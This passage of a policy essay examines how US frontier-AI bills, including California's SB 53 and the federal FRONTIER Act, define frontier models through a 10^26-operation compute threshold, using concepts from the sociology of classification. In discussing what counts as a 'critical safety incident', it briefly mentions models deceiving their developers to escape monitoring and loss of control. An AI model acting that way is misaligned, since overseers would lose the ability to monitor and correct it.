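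Rhetorical closure requires persuading the relevant groups, and many of them aren't persuaded. Hooker rejects the reasoning behind compute thresholds. Even a supporter of the FRONTIER Act, Andrew Freedman of Fathom, said in a statement carried by Capitol Releases that writing perfect rules and "freezing them in place won't work". Freedman was arguing for independent verifiers, not against 10^26 in particular, but his statement still suggests that the matter isn't settled.

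The history better fits closure by redefinition of the problem, in which a dispute ends because people take up a different question. In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues asked whether a model could be dangerous, and found that nobody could answer before testing it. American lawmakers instead asked how much compute developers had used, which developers could answer. People who disagreed about the danger could accept this measure for their own reasons, just as racing cyclists accepted Dunlop's air tyre because it was fast.

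The comparison goes no further, because racing cyclists who wanted speed no longer had to decide whether vibration was a problem, while a developer that crosses 10^26 operations in California must immediately consider catastrophic risk. The developer therefore has a legal duty to address the original question. The FRONTIER Act raises the same question in its procedure for revising the definition, which requires the regulator to set the thresholds at the level "best calculated" to include the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and leave out those that don't. The regulator can't do that by counting operations. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a bill from June, revives SB 1047's term "covered model" and lists dangerous capabilities, such as speeding up cyberattacks or automating AI research.

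Much of the disagreement has moved to another term, "critical safety incident". California's SB 53 counts most kinds of incident only if they cause harm. The Great American AI Act draft dropped the requirement of actual harm, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, but it also left out models that deceive their developers to escape monitoring. The federal FRONTIER Act put such deception back in the definition, and it counts loss of control whether or not anyone is hurt. The Hugging Face break-in would have been much more likely to be reportable under the FRONTIER Act than under SB 53.

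So American lawmakers have nearly settled one narrow question, which models a frontier law should start from, by using a compute threshold. Michigan's bill is an exception because it has no such threshold. The Carnegie Endowment found in July 2025 that the bill still shared important features with the California and New York bills, including published safety protocols. The three legislatures could agree on what developers should do without first agreeing on what a frontier model was, which is how people use a boundary object.

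### What the loose terms had held together

The vague terms of 2021 to 2023 let people with many different worries join the same conversation. The Stanford group that coined "foundation model" was concerned about weapons, disinformation, bias, energy use, concentrated power, and defects that every product built on a model would inherit. The American frontier definitions mainly address catastrophic risks, and people with other worries have turned to other categories.

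The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (2026) keeps Stanford's term, "foundation model". It would have the Federal Trade Commission set requirements for telling the public about training data and algorithms. In February, Senators Adam Schiff and John Curtis introduced a copyright bill about "generative AI models" (Office of Sen. Adam Schiff, 2026). Developers would have to notify the Register of Copyrights before releasing one and include a summary of the copyrighted works they had used. Ten months later, Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act, which is about frontier models. Schiff therefore uses two categories for two concerns, and a single model could easily belong to both.

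In India, Ravindran and colleagues start from concerns about cost, energy and unequal access to computing. They propose that a public agency first establish what a task requires, then ask whether it needs AI at all, and finally choose the smallest model that is good enough. They also want a cap on total resource use, so that more efficient models don't simply lead to more computing. Compute therefore means something different to them than it does in California's law. California treats it as a sign of possible danger, with no legal effect until it reaches 10^26 operations, while Ravindran and colleagues treat it as a use of resources that matters at any scale.

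The definitions do not fully explain why these concerns were left out. SB 53 was meant to address catastrophes, and legislatures have long dealt with copyright and energy in separate laws. But the EU's example suggests that the choice of category also mattered. Its general-purpose category is wide enough to support duties on copyright and training data. A category that begins at 10^26 operations would be too narrow for those duties, because a developer can copy a novelist's work into a model of any size.

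A draft statute by Ball instead defines "frontier AI research and development" as an activity, namely attempting to develop or train advanced models on extensive and diverse data. This definition is closer to what some of Anderljung's group preferred in 2023, and it suits a law about how companies behave.

### A package without a method

The sociologist Joan Fujimura thought boundary objects were too loose to explain how scientists come to agree on facts. *Crafting Science* (1992) describes how cancer research changed when many laboratories adopted the theory that certain normal genes can turn into cancer genes, together with standard techniques for cutting, copying and comparing DNA. Fujimura called this combination a standardized package. The theory was flexible enough for virologists and geneticists to apply to their own problems, while the shared techniques limited what each could do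 with it and made their results comparable.

Fujimura's idea, though not about legislation, describes the American laws better than closure does. A state that adopts California's definition of a frontier model usually also adopts its requirements for safety frameworks, transparency reports and incident reports. New York legislators can adopt them all for their own reasons, and a company can use much the same paperwork in each state.

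Neither state's law sets out a detailed standard method for counting operations, so two developers who report the same total may have measured different things. The FRONTIER Act changes the wording, which could add to the confusion.

Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star, in *Sorting Things Out* (1999), were more interested in what a classification leaves out. They studied a list of nursing tasks that researchers at the University of Iowa drew up so that hospital records would show what nurses did. Administrators could then see, count and manage the tasks on the list, but any work missing from it remained as hard to see as before. Bowker and Star argued that every category favours some points of view and silences others, and that people stop noticing this once the category is part of routine paperwork.

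This reading again extends their argument to a case they did not consider. It implies that the most important category in SB 53 is an unnamed one, which contains everything that is not a frontier model. Heron is in it, along with the smallest ESM3, millions of harmless programs, and the efficient model that equals the world's best. Their developers file no frontier reports, so the state has no routine way to tell them apart.

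The July text of the FRONTIER Act would make that category hard to leave. Every two years the regulator would have to review the thresholds, decide whether an increase was warranted and publish its reasons. It could raise them by regulation but could not lower them. If evaluators found in 2028 that a class of models trained with 3 × 10^25 operations could do what Heron does, Congress would have to pass new legislation to cover those models.
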